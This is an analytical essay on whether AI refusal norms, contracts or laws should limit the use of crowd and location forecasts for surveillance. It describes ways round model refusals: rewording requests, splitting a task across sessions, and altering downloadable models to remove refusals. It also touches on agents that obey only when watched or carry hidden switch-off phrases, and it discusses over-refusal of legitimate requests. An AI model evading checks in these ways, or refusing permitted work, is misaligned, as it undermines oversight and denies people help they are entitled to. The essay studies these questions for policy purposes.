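MoveGPT can't refuse to forecast a crowd. Its input doesn't include who is asking or why, and its output is a probability for every square in the city, which can't express a refusal. A relief agency and a police chief who enter the same stops get the same numbers. A developer could train such a model to give useless forecasts for certain squares, such as those around a parliament, but the ambulance service would get the same useless forecasts.

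### Where a norm can sit

A company that wants to limit crowd forecasts therefore has to put the limit in another part of the system.

| Place for the limit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out visits to clinics and places of worship | The model can still learn that the streets around a mosque fill up on Fridays |
| Released detail | Publish weekly averages for whole districts | Useless for evacuations, which need tonight's figures for each road |
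| Access terms | Serve only approved customers and log their queries | Works only if someone reads the logs |
| Language model that calls the mobility model | Train it to refuse to help break up a lawful march | A customer who holds the mobility model can query it directly |

Of these limits, only a rule in the language model is strictly a model-level norm. It is also the only one that can depend on the reason for a request, because the user makes the request in words.

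Even a language model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's intent or what will happen to its answer, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, gives an example in a personal post on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). An AI tax inspector told to audit someone may have no way to find out that a politician picked the target, whereas a human inspector might learn this from the news after work.

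If a model asked about a crowd can search the web, it could check whether a march is due in the square that day. It still couldn't tell whether a police chief wants to stop the march or send enough first-aiders.

### The people whom coercion needs

The main argument for model-level norms has four premises:

1. Coercing a population takes many cooperating people, and some of them refuse.
2. AI could replace many of those people.
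3. The law does not yet forbid much of what an AI workforce could do.
4. A rule trained into a model would bring back some of the lost refusals wherever the model runs.

History partly supports the premise that repression depends on many people's cooperation. In East Germany, Barak notes, one per cent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that an autocracy can be only as repressive as the people carrying out its orders are willing to be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, recalls the East German border guards who would not shoot at people trying to cross in 1989. His other example is weaker because it involves preventing an error, not an act of repression. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, broke protocol by not passing on a missile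 warning that he judged to be false.

But East Germany found its informants, and the authorities in Xinjiang found 200,000 officials to monitor households. People's refusal to take part seems to have been a real check, but one that could fail for decades at a time.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives another reason to train models to refuse, one that doesn't depend on conscience. Officials who obey an illegal order risk prison, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents loyal to their users without regard to the law. Human staff can also leak documents, as somebody did with the Xinjiang police bulletin. A model that declines a task doesn't alert anyone outside, so training it to refuse would replace only part of the check that human staff provided.

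To show how cheaply AI could replace people, Patel works out the cost of watching every security camera in America. Processing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, comes to about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Location data would be far cheaper to process. Suppose 330 million people each produce 30 points a day, and each point takes 20 tokens. At the same price, the yearly cost is

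330,000,000 × 30 × 20 × 365 × ($0.10 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $7 million

That pays for reading each point once. Useful analysis would cost more, but a mid-sized police force could still afford it.

Governments need more than analysts to coerce people, however. A government can use a forecast to choose which station to close, but it still needs officers at the entrance. Automatic checks reduce that need, as China's health codes did when a red code could keep someone off a train. The need for human cooperation limits coercion, and AI threatens that limit most where machines already control access.

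### What the law leaves open

In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the legal scholar Michael Dorf examines the premise that the law lags behind by asking why Anthropic needed an exception for mass surveillance. If such surveillance is already illegal, a contract that allows only lawful uses already excludes it.

One argument for building refusal into the models is that the law probably permits some mass surveillance. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow a government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently nobody could have sifted the recordings, but AI could work out from them what most citizens think of the government. Location traces that a government buys are in a similar position. Patel overstates the gap in the law when he writes that people have no constitutional protection for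 data they share with a company, because *Carpenter* had already protected a week of phone-location records.

Another answer is that the government interprets the law first, sometimes in secret. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had legal authority to collect records "relevant" to an investigation and used it to justify collecting the whole country's phone records. He adds that no government will call its own programme mass surveillance.

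The premise therefore holds for the United States today, but that may change. Amodei himself wants civil-liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, which would leave less for company rules to cover.

### How far a trained rule travels

The weakest of the four premises is that a trained rule goes wherever the model goes. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, report that Anthropic's spokesperson said models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The company's court filings also describe its government models as less likely to refuse. The customers with the most power to coerce people may therefore get the version with the fewest refusals. Downloadable models have a different problem, because users can alter them. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, doing so removed most of the models' refusals.

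Barak argues that safeguards can be imperfect and still prevent mass surveillance, because "mass" means a great many uses. This is a better argument for monitoring than for refusal. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the ways of asking for a profile, an agency can look for wording that works and reuse it a million times. A monitor gets a fresh chance at every use. Suppose it flags one query in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of 10,000 queries is

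0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000. Somebody has to see the flags, though, and Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores from the Pentagon's version of Claude. Counting queries also fails for crowd forecasts. Profiling a million people takes a million profiles, but a single forecast can be enough to close a square to all of them.

### Who should decide

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, asks what standard should decide the permitted uses of AI if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The public didn't elect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and can't vote him out. Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who says terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" need constant interpretation, so whoever writes a restriction ends up making military policy. OpenAI agrees in principle that such decisions shouldn't belong to "a small group of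 private actors".

Thompson shares much of the concern about surveillance. He writes that many supposed safeguards against it were only the difficulty of carrying it out, which AI removes. He proposes new laws and stronger oversight. He also argues that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company set terms for its use.

Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for government oversight of AI, replies that this argument moves from predicting what a powerful state will do to saying that people should accept it. Against Luckey, he argues that a government's right to run its army doesn't include a right to force a company to work on a project it objects to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* similarly argues that a company may follow its conscience until a law compels it to do otherwise. Amodei accepted in his public statement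 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans backed company limits on military use of AI as wanted no such limits. That weakens the claim that such limits go against public opinion, although the poll didn't ask whether they should be in contracts or built into the models.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, takes a middle position in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. Defence contracts often limit how the military may use a product. A manufacturer might certify a fighter jet only up to a certain altitude. Ball considers telling the military that it may not fly higher a policy decision, and he thinks companies probably shouldn't impose restrictions of that kind. By that test, a company could reasonably refuse to let its model match names to location traces because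 the model makes mistakes, but refusing because the surveillance would be wrong is harder to defend. But Ball also calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke" and warns against treating democratic control as the same thing as government control.

The objection about legitimacy applies more strongly to a trained rule than to a contract. A customer can read a clause and reject it, but may discover a trained refusal only in the middle of a job. Klaassen and Schroeder point out that Anthropic writes, applies and revises its constitution with no outside body to appeal to. They argue that because the constitution relies more on good judgement than on fixed rules, it gives more power to the company that defines good judgement. OpenAI responds by keeping its fixed prohibitions few and publishing them. It says that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society,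 it would be judging morality "at a very broad level".

Refusal can become less legitimate as it becomes more effective. If only one company refuses, an agency can go to a competitor, so the refusal protects few people and does not override the agency's decision. But if every major company refuses, the rule works much like a law that no legislature passed. A company can reduce this problem by refusing only requests that target conduct protected by existing rights, such as attending a lawful march.

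O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan go further and propose that the law determine what models refuse, which would leave the decision to elected lawmakers. AI agents that carry out surveillance, investigations or imprisonment for the government would have to refuse illegal orders, and Congress could withhold an agency's funding until a set test showed that its agents did so.

This proposal would do little about location traces for now, because a law-following agent would analyse bought traces as long as buying them is lawful. It also leaves open whose reading of the law counts. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether the requirement would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. An agent that had to accept the government's own legal opinion would have gone along with the phone-records programme. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) adds the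 technical objection that nobody can reduce a trained model's behaviour to fixed rules, so it may be impossible to build one that can't break the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that agents might obey the law only while someone watches them, or might contain a hidden phrase that switches the limits off.

### The same forecast for rescue and repression

A forecast of where 4,000 people will be at noon on Saturday is as useful to a riot squad as to an ambulance service. OpenAI notes that whether a military operation counts as attack or defence can depend on its purpose and context, so it checks each use against its principles rather than sorting operations into attack and defence. Some of those principles, such as the ban on retaliation, also depend on purpose, which a user can choose not to disclose.

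The rarer harmful requests are, the more legitimate users a model turns away for each harmful one it stops. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests for crowd forecasts, ten of them from officials who want to stop a lawful march. A language model that refuses eight of those ten, and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the other 990, turns away about 50 legitimate users to stop eight harmful ones. That could be justified if the harm is mass arrest, but not if the police could learn the meeting point from a poster. Organisers usually announce where a march starts, so a forecast often adds little unless the gathering is unannounced. People outside the companies don't know what proportion of real requests are harmful.

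Models can also refuse legitimate requests and comply with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues found that models from Chinese companies refused to help citizens with lawful petitions. Hall found that models that rejected an explicit request to help with repression would still maintain the code for it.

Refusal is also less effective if governments can use other models. Patel predicted in March 2026 that by 2028 a government turned down by the leading companies could run an open model good enough to describe what a camera sees. Much repression can be done with simpler technology, such as the simple rules used in Xinjiang. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merging databases and weak oversight, don't depend on advanced or accurate AI. A refusal norm in the best commercial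 models would therefore mostly stop users who need those models, such as a small police department without engineers.

Patel accepts that open models will weaken any company's red lines but still defends having them. Once surveillance is cheap, he argues, the main obstacle to it is the shared expectation that a free country doesn't do it, and a public refusal strengthens that expectation. No one has measured this effect. It also depends on people hearing about the refusal. A contract dispute reported in newspapers reaches more people than a model declining an analyst's request.

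### Law, contracts and uncollected data

| Limit | Whom it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Every agency in the country, whatever model it uses | Slow to change, and no hold over foreign states |
| Contract terms | One customer | The company may not see what the customer does |
| Trained refusal | Users of the unaltered model | Special versions, rewording and other models |
| Not collecting the data | Everyone, including thieves and future governments | Relief agencies and planners lose the data too |

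Law has the widest reach and the best claim to legitimacy. Richman (2026), in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*, reports that Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights. Patel also wants laws, but only against specific harmful uses and government abuse. He fears that an AI regulator with broad powers could classify a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a threat to national security. That fear is reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

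Contracts are quicker, but they can add less than their wording suggests. According to Barak, OpenAI and the Pentagon have an explicit understanding that OpenAI's models won't carry out domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data on Americans. He adds that the deal left out the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now and let OpenAI place its own engineers with the customer. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which draws on readers' study of national security law, found little in the public parts of the agreement that goes beyond existing statutes. Barak expects the safeguards and monitoring to matter more than the contract's wording.

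Not collecting the data is the only limit that doesn't rely on anyone's later good behaviour. When Google moved Location History onto users' devices, it could no longer answer police demands for data on everyone near a crime scene, and a new government can't reverse that by changing a policy. But if such records had never been collected, nobody could have used them to find the people who fled Port-au-Prince. Carriers also have to record which mast a phone uses for the network to work, though they could delete the records sooner.

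### Four requests and a draft norm

Here is an invented norm for a language model that can call a mobility model:

- Refuse to forecast or track people because of their lawful political or religious activity if the result would help to stop or punish it.
- Refuse to list individual devices unless a court or similar independent body has approved the request.
- Otherwise help with crowd forecasts, in no more detail than the task needs.

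The table applies it to four requests from public authorities.

| | Forecast evacuation routes | Plan bus lines | Predict where a protest will form, to prevent it | List the devices that attended a protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Residents of a flood zone | All passengers | People at a political event | People at a political event |
| Purpose | Get people out | Match buses to demand | Stop the gathering | Not stated |
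| Authority and oversight | Emergency agency with a public plan | Transport authority with a public plan | Police, perhaps with no outside approval | Police, perhaps with a warrant |
| Detail needed | Each road, hour by hour | Districts, in a typical week | Each square, hour by hour | Each device |
| Means of appeal | Residents can ignore advice | Passengers can complain before a change | Organisers can sue if they learn in time | People on the list seldom hear of it |
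| Result | Help | Help | Refuse | Refuse without approval |

The bus request and the device list differ from the other requests in their level of detail. A provider can also enforce a limit on detail without trusting anyone, by supplying weekly averages to the transport authority and never supplying device lists. But the evacuation and protest requests need the same detail, so any limit that blocks the protest request also blocks the evacuation one.

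Those two requests differ in target and purpose, but a model can use that difference only if the user reveals it. Without the words "to prevent it", the protest request would look like event planning. Existing company rules don't settle how a model should respond either. OpenAI's ban on retaliation, for example, doesn't obviously cover stopping a march beforehand.

The requester's authority does little to distinguish the four requests, because a public body makes each of them. It matters a great deal within the device request, where a detective who has a warrant and is investigating a killing at the protest has a much better claim than a security service compiling a file on dissidents. A language model can't check whether a warrant is genuine, so the provider's staff or an outside body would have to do that before granting access. The right to appeal also works better as a condition on the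 agency than as a test the model applies, because a court, unlike a model, can require the police to notify people on a list once an investigation ends.

The norm would sometimes be too strict. When men in plain clothes attacked the bank depositors in Zhengzhou, a human rights lawyer might have wanted to know where the attackers' phones had come from. A model following the norm would refuse to help because no Chinese court would approve the request. It might also refuse to help police keep two hostile marches apart, if they describe the job as preventing one of them from reaching the square. March organisers worried about a crush could be refused too, if the model responds to the word "protest" without taking their purpose into account.

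A model built to refuse coercive requests would also miss some of them. An army could request evacuation routes for a rebellious district and put its roadblocks on them. A transport authority could use a bus forecast to cancel the Friday service to a mosque, and the request would look like any other timetable job. An agency trying to detect a march could ask one session to count phones in each square and another to flag unusual totals, without mentioning the march in either.

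A stricter refusal rule would stop models from answering some harmful requests, but they would also refuse more legitimate ones unless the provider added another safeguard. The provider could answer ambiguous requests for crowd forecasts and send a record of each to an independent auditor, who could compare the forecasts with the police closures that followed. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where no suitable body can oversee them. But an audit done after a march could only help people who plan to attend later ones.
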